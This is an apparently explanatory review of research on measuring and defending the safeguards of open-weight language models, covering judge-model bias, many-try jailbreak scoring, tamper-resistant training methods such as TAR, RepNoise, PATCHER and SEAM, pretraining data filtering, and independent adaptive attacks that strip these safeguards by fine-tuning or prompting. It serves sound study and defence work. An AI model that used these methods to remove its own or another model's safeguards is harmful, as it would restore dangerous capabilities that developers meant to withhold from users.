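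Defence papers can also overstate how well a safeguard works when the judge resembles the defence. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks answers a classifier labels harmful, and researchers score the result with a similar classifier. The filter removes the answers the judge would have caught, so the measured success rate falls almost to zero. Harmful answers that neither classifier detects still reach the user but don't count towards that rate. Filters matter little for downloaded models, since users can switch them off, but the same problem could arise if a developer used one classifier to choose a safeguard's training examples and a similar one to test it.

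Beyer and colleagues themselves give the best defence of judge models. They argue that language is ambiguous, no rule will cover every case, and nobody can afford human readers at this scale. Judges have also improved as researchers have written stricter definitions. They add that image generation advanced rapidly despite metrics that critics considered biased, so poor measurement does not always stop a field. The comparison with image generation is fair but limited, because anyone can see that a generated picture has improved, while few people can tell whether an answer about a pathogen is more dangerous than the last one.

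### Repeated tries

Some attacks send one carefully prepared request and score the answer. Others try repeatedly and count the request as a success if any try works. If each try has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that 96 tries all fail is 0.95⁹⁶, or about 0.7 per cent, so the attack succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time.

The 5 per cent could also be the judge's error rate. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on more than 99 per cent of requests, if the errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one attack, which makes up to 10,000 tries on a single request, benefited disproportionately from judges' mistakes.

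Real tries are not independent, because they share the same request, model and judge. A model may almost always answer one request and never answer another, however often someone asks. A judge that misreads one answer will probably misread a similar answer to the same question. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success for each of 100 requests and found that it varied. Making the model's output more random left the average nearly unchanged, except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how the chances were spread across requests.

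The spread matters a good deal, as these invented cases with the same average show.

| How the 5 per cent average arises | Success with one try | Success with 96 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5 per cent chance | 5 per cent | Over 99 per cent |
| Half the requests have a 10 per cent chance, the rest none | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Five requests in 100 always succeed, the rest never | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |

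Nobody can therefore work out a many-try success rate from a one-try rate, or compare a method that reports one with a method that reports the other. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, a comparison that more data would not make meaningful.

The success rate also depends on how the researchers choose among the tries. They may use a separate program to pick the most promising answer and then show that answer to the judge, much as an attacker would have to pick one. If the judge picks instead, the attack counts as successful whenever any answer satisfies the judge, so the rate cannot be lower and may be much higher.

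Many-try scoring is still more realistic for open-weight models in one respect. Beyer and colleagues observe that a company hosting a model could notice a customer sending thousands of near-identical requests. Someone running a downloaded model can repeat a request without anybody noticing. But that person still has to recognise the one good answer among hundreds, and someone who needs the model's help may not be able to.

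Chouldechova and colleagues analyze only attacks made through prompts, not those that alter the weights. Much of their analysis also applies to tampering papers, which use the same requests and judges. In tampering, repeated tries can take the form of training a model under many settings and reporting the best score, which gives a new method the same advantage if researchers ran the older methods only once.

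### When the old method already works

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues altered Llama 2 so that it answered more than 99 per cent of their harmful test requests. A new method tested on the same model and requests could improve that figure by less than one percentage point. This ceiling effect is common in tampering research because ordinary refusal training is so easy to remove. Near the ceiling, the judge's errors are larger than any improvement still possible.

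Ability benchmarks have the same problem. Ulurmak and Kurban describe an analysis of 60 widely used ones, 29 of which were highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that small differences were hard to interpret. Makers of ability benchmarks can write harder questions, but these are less help in testing the removal of refusals, because a model that no longer refuses will attempt them too.

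Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, suggest measuring how much computing an attack uses. They count its arithmetic operations, including those of any helper model and of the judge, and plot the success rate against the total. Unlike running time, this count doesn't depend on the hardware. They tested three jailbreaks on ten models, with at most ten tries per request. On a base model with 8 billion weights and no safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request, so they were equal by the usual measure. But the attack that used the most computing needed 6.4 times as much as the one that used the least to succeed on half the requests.

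The measure also helps when success rates are close. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, one attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time and another 94 per cent, but the first used about 70 per cent more computing to reach the halfway point. Someone who tested only the attack that needed the most computing would have concluded that size protects a model. From the smallest to the largest of three Qwen models, the computing needed for that attack rose 20-fold and its success rate fell from 99 to 73 per cent. For the attack that needed the least computing, the amount rose less than threefold and the success rate fell only from 99 to 94 per cent.

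The attacks still need little compute, though. The slower attack took three to ten hours for 200 requests on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request, and the others took seconds. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender could deter realistic attackers by making attacks require enough compute, but a 20-fold increase from a few seconds is unlikely to deter anybody. Counting compute would be more informative for safeguards designed to resist further training, where attacks might need much more of it, but the paper only covers attacks through prompts. Ehghaghi and colleagues also acknowledge that they rely on an automatic judge and do not include attacks adapted to a particular defence.

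On a model with ordinary refusal training, a new removal method can still be cheaper than earlier ones or do less damage to the model's other abilities, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method did. It can also explain something about the model. The success rate measures none of this, so it is now the least informative result for a paper to lead with.

### Running published attacks again

Several groups have tried to compare attacks under one set of conditions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and ran each under conditions as close as possible to those its paper described. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above the published figures. This small average difference does not by itself show that each published success rate is accurate.

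The average is near zero, but individual attacks scored from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it. The typical gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points, which is larger than the improvement in the first worked example. The procedure probably also raised the average somewhat. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, Fang and colleagues gave the agents another attempt at repairing it, but they had no matching step for attacks that scored too high.

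Still, the result suggests that authors have not systematically exaggerated their success rates. It gives less assurance about what those rates mean, because Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own definition of success wherever they could, and so would also have reproduced its judge's mistakes.

Their work also shows how a researcher can unintentionally make rival methods look weak. For five of the attacks, the agents worked once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5 per cent without the code and 86.3 per cent with it, against a published average of 77 per cent. These five included some of the most intricate attacks, so the effect is probably smaller in general. But a researcher who rebuilds an earlier method from its written description could easily underestimate its success rate by 10 or 20 points.

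Even when the code works, small choices can change the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran several versions of the same well-known attack on the same Llama model, each a reasonable implementation. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent, depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation. Papers often leave such details out.

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one set of requests and one judge. Success depended heavily on the pairing of attack and model, and one attack ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average success rate, 9 per cent, and half the attacks failed on it completely. Yet one attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time, and an attacker needs only one that works. Rando and colleagues likewise say that models have become safer on average but hardly safer in the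 worst case. None of the 30 attacks involved tampering with the model, which is also possible when a model can be downloaded.

Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks also shows the risk of ranking methods by a single score. The attack with the highest average success rate, 87 per cent, fell to zero when they switched on eight defences together. Another, which had averaged 63 per cent, still succeeded 36 per cent of the time. The first attack relied on variations of known prompts, which filters recognise easily. Chu and colleagues hope their results will help researchers avoid incremental work, and they ask for less attention to modified versions of known prompts. However, all eight defences are outside the model's weights, so the change in ranking matters mainly to companies that host models.

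The study covered only a small part of the field, since public lists already recorded more than 200 jailbreaks. It used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, which was better than earlier methods when checked against human annotators but still imperfect. The researchers also say they lacked the knowledge to assess the quality of the harmful answers.

### Models built to resist fine-tuning

A high success rate is most informative when earlier methods failed to remove the safeguard. If somebody has checked the answers, such a result demonstrates a real weakness, which Rando and colleagues consider one of two good reasons for a paper. A low success rate is much harder to interpret, especially when the defender claims that a model can withstand further training.

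Image classifiers were easier to test. Researchers measured how each small change to a picture affected the classifier's error, then followed this slope, called a gradient, towards a mistake. Evaluators mainly had to make sure that the gradient was smooth and useful for finding mistakes, but many evaluations still went wrong.

An attacker who has the weights can change the model as well as the input. Training also follows a gradient, but across the model's weights, which Rando and colleagues say often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input. If a safeguard makes that gradient rough or misleading, ordinary training may stall while the model still has the dangerous ability, and another way of training might bring it out. The evaluator also has many more settings to get right, such as how fast to train and on what data.

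The attacker's goal is also looser. Someone attacking an image classifier had to leave the classifier intact, but someone removing a language model's safeguards may not mind making it worse at everything else if it gives the one answer they want. A test that rejects every attack that damages general ability may therefore miss some that would be useful to a real attacker.

A success rate of 5 per cent on a resistant model may mean that the safeguard withstood the attack or that the researchers trained the model badly when trying to remove it. Testing more requests and using a better judge would make the figure more precise but would not show which explanation is right. To find out, someone has to keep trying different attacks, and people who did not build the safeguard usually have more reason to do so.

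## How are safeguards made harder to remove?

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, so nearly all attempts to build lasting safeguards take place during training. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone standard refusal training and unlearning. Researchers have proposed many alternatives since 2023. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen of them, twelve published since 2025, and sorts them by how they try to hinder an attacker.

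Someone who tampers with a model usually wants it to answer harmful requests and still work well otherwise, and a defence can try to prevent either. Twelve of the fifteen methods try to keep harmful training from working. The other three let it work but make it ruin the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues call the first strategy anchoring and the second self-destruction.

### Four training objectives

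Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. Let θ (theta) stand for all the model's weights. The safety loss S(θ) is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the ability loss C(θ) is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. The harmful loss H(θ) is low when the model readily produces harmful answers, so an attacker's fine-tuning tries to lower H. Ordinary safety training lowers

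A(θ) = S(θ) + C(θ).

Zloczower and colleagues find that the fifteen defences change this objective in four ways. In the formulas below, the constants α, β and λ set how much each part counts.

Some developers train the model to stay safe when something disturbs its weights or internal activity:

max A(θ + δ) + λC(θ), for δ in Δ.

Here δ (delta) is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the developer prepares for, and "max" means training always uses the worst of them. Vaccine (2024), an early example, disturbs the model's internal activity. The protection covers only disturbances in Δ, and enough fine-tuning can change the weights in ways outside that set.

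RepNoise (2024) instead tries to destroy the information an attacker would build on:

A(θ) − βH(θ) + αP(θ).

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on harmful text. The penalty P(θ) shrinks as the model's internal activity on harmful text loses its structure, and RepNoise pushes that activity towards random noise. RepNoise affects the internal patterns that exist when the developer applies it, but later training may form new ones.

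Developers can also simulate the attack while they train:

A(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = attack(θ).

Here θ′ stands for the current model's weights after a simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want in the attacked model. The defence is anchoring if R is high when the attacked model no longer refuses, and self-destruction if R is high when it still does ordinary tasks well. CTRAP (2026) uses self-destruction, training the model to produce a fixed error symbol in ordinary conversation after one simulated harmful step.

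The remaining objective has no simulated attack and links harmful and harmless learning directly:

A(θ) + K(θ).

K(θ) is low when progress on harmful examples would make the model worse at harmless ones. SDD (2025) lowers it by training the model on data that pairs harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers. An attacker who trains this habit away should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

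The sorting is approximate. Zloczower and colleagues' table lists a method called AntiDote under the first objective, while their text describes it under the third. They list SEAM under the fourth, but it also pushes the harmful loss up, as the second does. Developers can combine the objectives, so one method may fall under several.

Rando's complaint that many attack papers are variations on a known theme partly applies to defences too, since fifteen named methods use four basic ideas. But small changes to a defence can matter more than small changes to an attack, because most defences still fail against ordinary attacks. The review's most useful result is that all four ideas share a weakness. Developers have to model the attacker in advance, as a limited disturbance, a short simulated attack or a fixed link between two kinds of learning, and real attackers don't have to match that model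 after release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that longer training would wear the protection down, and tested this on six of the methods.

### Training against simulated tampering

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, uses the third objective. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first give the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. They then fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measure how well the safeguard survived. Next, they adjust the original model in the direction that would have made the attacked copy safer. The same adjustment keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text accurate and its internal activity on that text close to what it was before. They repeat this cycle of attack and adjustment 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for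 refusals, each time copying the current model.

Calculating the adjustment exactly would require tracing how each change to the original model affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so they can calculate the adjustment on the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

Tamirisa and colleagues also had to decide what the training should penalise in the attacked copy. An earlier method made the attacker's loss as high as possible. When they tried this, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell, so the model resisted only the start of an attack. They instead rewarded the copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word in hazardous text. With this change, the simulated attacker eventually failed over all 64 steps.

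TAR's developers claimed that their safeguards withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They tested this on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with up to 26 attacks for each subject, most of them 500 steps long, including some that had broken earlier versions of TAR. The hazard test has multiple-choice questions on specialist knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both tests in the table.

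| Subject | Hazard test, no defence | Hazard test after attacks, best rival defence | Hazard test after attacks, TAR | General test, no defence | General test, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On the hazard test, models with TAR still scored fairly close to guessing after the attacks, while attackers recovered most of the knowledge from models with any of the four rival defences. But TAR also lowered the general score by 10.6 points on average, about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, though their summary generously describes TAR as preserving benign capabilities. Few developers would accept such a loss in a model that has to compete for users.

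TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Averaged across five tampering attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 64 per cent of the time on the model with TAR and 73 per cent on the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also reduced the model's score on a ten-point test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3. Protection varied against attacks that differed from those simulated in training, although Tamirisa and colleagues expected that further training could close particular gaps.

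### Longer simulated attacks

A real attacker can train for thousands of steps, far more than the 64 that TAR simulates. Longer simulations could help, but they soon require too much compute because TAR runs new ones before every adjustment to the model.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, presents a cheaper method called PATCHER. The researchers simulate an attack of 300 steps, record the total change it makes to the weights, and reuse that change for up to 1,000 adjustments before simulating a new attack. If δ is now the recorded change, each adjustment lowers

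αS(θ + δ) + (1 − α)S(θ),

with α usually set to one half. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack's change added.

They support this with a mathematical argument about the defender's error, meaning how far the direction of each adjustment is from the ideal one. Suppose the simulated attack has t steps and the real one has T, with t no larger than T. For small steps of size η (eta), and some assumptions about how smoothly the losses change, the relative error is at most about

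η[aT + b(T − t)],

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, while reusing an old δ adds only a much smaller one. But the first term remains even when t equals T, and it grows with the length of the real attack. The guarantee therefore weakens as the attacker trains for longer, even if the defender simulates every step. The argument also assumes that the defender uses the same data and step size as the attacker, which nobody can arrange in practice.

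In the main tests, the attacker trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps. The model then answered 18 per cent of the AdvBench requests, compared with 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. The 67.5 per cent reduction given in the summary is relative to the 56 per cent. On two other sets of requests, the rate fell from 39 to 18 per cent and from 59 to 27 per cent. The researchers repeated each test five times and reported the spread, which is more careful than most work in this field.

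The protection was weaker against harmful training data from a different source. With one such dataset, the model answered 71 per cent of the AdvBench requests, only slightly fewer than the 76 per cent after ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. Simulating 300 steps instead of 50 helped a great deal, but longer simulations brought diminishing gains, perhaps because the simulated and real attacks used different data. Casper and colleagues note that defences of this type train against a narrow range of tampering and suggest widening it. These results support that suggestion, since longer simulated attacks gave little protection against some unfamiliar data.

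Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors. The model could still learn mathematics from later fine-tuning about as well as before. The researchers also tested TAR on the same small model. After the attack, that version answered 91 per cent of the AdvBench requests, a worse result than with ordinary safety training. The cause may be TAR itself or the way the researchers adapted and tuned it.

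### Making harmful training damage the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that most defences only slow harmful fine-tuning. Each step still makes the model more harmful, so an attacker who takes larger steps or uses more data eventually succeeds. Their method, SEAM, therefore makes each harmful step damage the model's ordinary abilities.

It does this with gradients. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss and h the gradient of the loss on harmless tasks, so that each points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. An attacker lowers the harmful loss by moving the weights a small distance η against g. To a first approximation, the harmless loss then changes by

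−η(g · h).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, g · h is positive and harmful training also lowers the harmless loss, making the model slightly better at ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposite directions and the product is negative, so that harmful training raises the harmless loss instead. K(θ) in the fourth objective is the cosine of the angle between g and h, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

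A short attack might still do too little damage to matter, so SEAM also pushes the harmful loss up. The attacker then has to take more steps to bring it down, and each step does more damage. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using refusals that GPT-4o wrote. Zloczower and colleagues say that every defence they surveyed includes a term for performance on harmless tasks, but SEAM has no separate term for this. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal examples preserved the model's usefulness better than such a term did.

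To lower K, they need to know how the two gradients change as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full answer would be a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, which is too large to compute. They estimate what they need by comparing gradients at slightly different weights, and they prove a limit on the estimate's error. The main model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, needed only 500 training steps on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. They also used four other Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

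Wang and colleagues claim that a weak attack on a model protected with SEAM leaves it safe, while a strong one makes it collapse until it is unusable. They report that protected models keep their general skills on four benchmarks and can still learn four harmless tasks through fine-tuning. In their comparisons, SEAM beats several earlier defences, including TAR, on both resistance and usefulness.

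The defence, the attacks and the judge all drew on one public collection of harmful questions and answers, so the test of harmfulness is less independent than it should be. Wang and colleagues kept the attack examples separate from those used to train SEAM, but an attacker with different data might still do better, and the judge may miss the same kinds of harm that the defence misses. It is also uncertain how long the link between the two gradients lasts, because training establishes it around the released weights and the attack then moves the weights away from that point.

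Some attackers need only one dangerous answer, so the collapse also has to be severe enough to ruin harmful answers. It must spare legitimate users whose data the safeguard may treat as harmful, such as a team training a content moderator on examples of abuse. Testing on four harmless fine-tuning tasks doesn't cover that case.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All the methods above modify a model that has already learned most of what it will know. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues instead trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They again used specialist but fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

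The filter kept any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of key terms, which was about 92 per cent of the pretraining text. The strictest version discarded the rest, which made up 8.4 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of those in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and discarded only about 5 per cent of that phase's documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

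The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading, but much closer to chance on questions related to biological threats. A model could score 46 per cent on the original version of the threat test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder format in which the model doesn't see the choices together.

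The attackers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of specialist text. The filtered models still did not recover the knowledge, whereas the older defences in the comparison withstood less than a tenth as much hostile training. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal activity. It also failed quickly under harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles, which did not weaken the filtered models' safeguard. This is a large practical advantage, because Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that users can weaken a safeguard by accident.

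Filtering has drawbacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so their filter also removed a good deal of ordinary biology, and they warn that this may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size, and they did not know how filtering would work in larger ones. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who finds a flaw in its filter after pretraining may have to repeat the whole run.

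The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers to test how well a filtered model can use information that someone supplies. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The danger may be limited, because anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

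The researchers also tried to make the knowledge even harder to recover by teaching their models false biology. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised scores on the hazard test, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with biology in general.

Filtering also helps much less with simple tendencies, such as using abusive language or trying to comply with any request. Two other groups filtered toxic and other harmful text out of their pretraining data, but even after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues attacked one group's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

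They hypothesise that filtering can remove a technical fact because the fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can learn a propensity, such as being rude or saying yes, from almost any text. They add that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. In a later review, Casper and colleagues broadly agree, finding that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simple propensities or very narrow scientific topics. The review leaves open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Even in a technical field, success may depend on details, since OpenAI researchers found the filtering used for gpt-oss ineffective.

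Filtering training data cannot replace refusal training, because refusing is a behavioral tendency and most everyday misuse, such as writing threats or scam messages, needs no rare knowledge. Filtering is most useful against the few harms that depend on specialist facts, but these include some of the worst.

### What "resistant" can mean

Since enough data and training can undo any safeguard, "resistant" can only mean that removal takes more of both. Tamirisa and colleagues make this explicit by excluding attackers whose computing power would be a significant fraction of that used in pretraining, because such people could train their own model without safeguards. This is a sensible upper limit, but the tests stay far below it. The hostile training in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the model. Nobody has shown that any of these safeguards would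 hold across most of the range between that amount and the limit.

Attacks also don't get harder in proportion to the number of steps. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the computer, software and skill to run several thousand. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which is within reach of a determined individual with some money. Developers also tend to claim more resistance than others can confirm. Casper and colleagues found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while in outside tests the best of these trained-in defences withstood several hundred steps.

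The cost of good training data may be a more serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that the stand-in hazard test and its matching texts cost over $200,000 to make. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

Measured resistance reflects the best attack tried so far, so a better attack can only lower it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter capability limits for models they plan to release than for models they host, because a hosted model's other protections can reduce some of the risk.

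## What happened when independent researchers tested these safeguards?

The developers of TAR, SEAM and similar safeguards chose the attacks for their own tests. Researchers did the same in the 2010s when they tried to protect image-recognition systems from adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered pictures, designed to make a system err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that few of these defences had succeeded and that other researchers had quickly found serious errors in the evaluations of most of them.

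### The rule from image recognition

Attackers had tuned existing methods against earlier defences, so a new defence could block those methods without being any safer. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how the defence works and designs an attack against it. They call an evaluation that doesn't attempt this "fundamentally flawed".

If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. Testers should also assume that the attacker knows the defence, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. This assumption is realistic for open-weight models, because attackers have the whole model and often a paper describing its safeguard.

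The rule requires developers to state which attackers they mean to stop, because otherwise no experiment could disprove their claim. It also requires testers to use only attacks that fit that description. If a developer claims protection against small changes to a picture, an attack that uses large changes may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

Carlini and colleagues think developers find it hard to test their own defences. Someone who has put a lot of effort into a defence easily believes in it when attacks fail, but attacks often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in running them. Simple checks help catch these mistakes. For example, if doubling the length of an attack makes it succeed more often, the tester stopped too soon.

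In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues applied the rule to published defences whose papers already contained an evaluation. For each defence, they looked for possible weaknesses in its paper and code, then designed an attack to exploit them. They describe each defence before the attack on it and invite readers to work out their own attack before reading on.

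In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that most language-model researchers were repeating an earlier mistake by testing their defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or on general-purpose attacks given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user. They adapted automated attacks to each defence and ran an attack competition with more than 500 people. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

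In two cases, attacks succeeded more often when they were adapted to the defence. The developers of one defence had reported that a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96 per cent with adapted attacks. Against another defence, their attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without using knowledge of how the defence worked and 95 per cent of the time with it. On a selected group of tests, the automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded every time.

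Most of these 12 defences use special prompts or separate filters, which matter little once someone has downloaded a model. One of them, circuit breaking, is part of the weights, and attacks on it reached a 100 per cent success rate without changing the model.

The standard Nasr and colleagues use does not apply unchanged to tampering. They deliberately give the attacker a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call it secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day. No tamper-resistant safeguard is likely to pass that test.

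*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that burglary ratings for safes are a better comparison. One such rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Testers of tamper resistance can likewise check whether a safeguard lasts as long as its developers said it would against the tools they had in mind.

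### The same attacks, run again

Xiangyu Qi had led the 2023 study in which harmless training data weakened refusals. For the new test, his group from Princeton University and Google, which included Carlini, chose TAR and RepNoise because their developers had clearly stated which attackers they meant to stop. The group tested the safeguards only against those attackers, who fine-tune a model and do nothing else to it. It also used the protected models the developers had released, so a faulty copy could not explain the results.

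RepNoise's developers reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Fine-tuning normally presents examples in random order, but their code kept the order fixed, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three training speeds, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

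They then repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks, five times each, on the model meant to lack hazardous knowledge of biology. According to the original paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had brought the model back to about 45 per cent on the hazard test, where guessing scores 25 per cent. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60 per cent, close to the unprotected model's score. The developers had reported their results accurately, but they had run each attack only once, so they could not show how much the results varied. This variation matters because an attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result.

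The same attacks succeeded more often and more consistently against both defences when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used one. Small changes to the training settings had a similar effect.

They found one of those changes by asking why TAR worked. In two attacks that TAR still sometimes stopped, the model's error rose sharply during the first few training steps. They suspected that this instability, more than any lasting loss of knowledge, defeated the attacker. When they designed the training to avoid it, the model recovered most of its score every time. This is adaptive evaluation as Carlini and colleagues meant it, and through it they learned something about the defence that they would have missed by repeating the old attacks.

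Qi and colleagues also tested whether the developers had removed the knowledge at all, reasoning that training on unrelated text cannot restore information a model has lost. They trained the TAR model on text that its developers had selected as harmless material to keep, and the model's hazard score largely recovered. The RepNoise model regained much of its tendency to answer harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. Both defences had apparently hidden the information instead of erasing it, and Tse and colleagues say the same of unlearning in general.

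The hazard score also depended on how the testers asked the questions. An early TAR model scored close to random guessing in the standard multiple-choice format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions as a conversation and read the full answers, it scored above 45 per cent. The TAR developers asked them to use a newer version. It did not have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to ordinary biology questions. The protected model also did noticeably worse when tested on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had covered, and it answered some harmful requests that the unprotected model refused.

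Averaging the results also made the defence look stronger. The developers' average covered 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same approach on the same text with different settings. Two used a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and that both teams found could get past the safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that 26 attacks leave the hazard score at 28 per cent and two raise it to 65 per cent. The average is 30.6 per cent, which looks like successful protection, although an attacker would use one of the two that work.

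The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The abstract of the version published in 2025 claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues still conclude that TAR was the first method to withstand their own deliberate attempts to break it (red-teaming). The two groups seem to have been on good terms, since each thanks members of the other for discussions.

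Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both defences may still make some attacks harder, and that protection against accidental damage would be useful even if determined attackers could get through. Their result with harmless examples casts doubt on whether the defences provide that protection, but earlier researchers had identified such examples as unusually harmful to safety, so ordinary users might do less damage.

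Qi and colleagues attacked protected models and showed that a team could run its tests in good faith and still publish a resistance figure that depended on the order of the training examples.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are designed to withstand further training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested them against two well-known attacks that involve no training, reasoning that an attacker may only have to get past a model's refusals. They applied TAR and SEAM to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion weights and sent the models harmful requests from three public collections.

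According to their summary, the attacks raised success rates on protected models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. However, the TAR version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 started higher, answering 29 per cent of the HarmBench requests with no attack, compared with 7 per cent for the unprotected model. The table gives the results for that size of model under the stronger of the two methods. The last column comes from a separate analysis of repeated tries, which should have produced the same figures.

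| Requests | Model | No attack | Stronger method, main results | Same method, repeated-tries analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Unprotected | 5% | 97% | – |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 62% | 68% |
| HarmBench | Unprotected | 7% | 97% | – |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 93% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 33% | 77% |
| Third collection | Unprotected | 13% | 85% | – |
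| Third collection | SEAM | 2% | 73% | 73% |
| Third collection | TAR | 5% | 26% | 26% |

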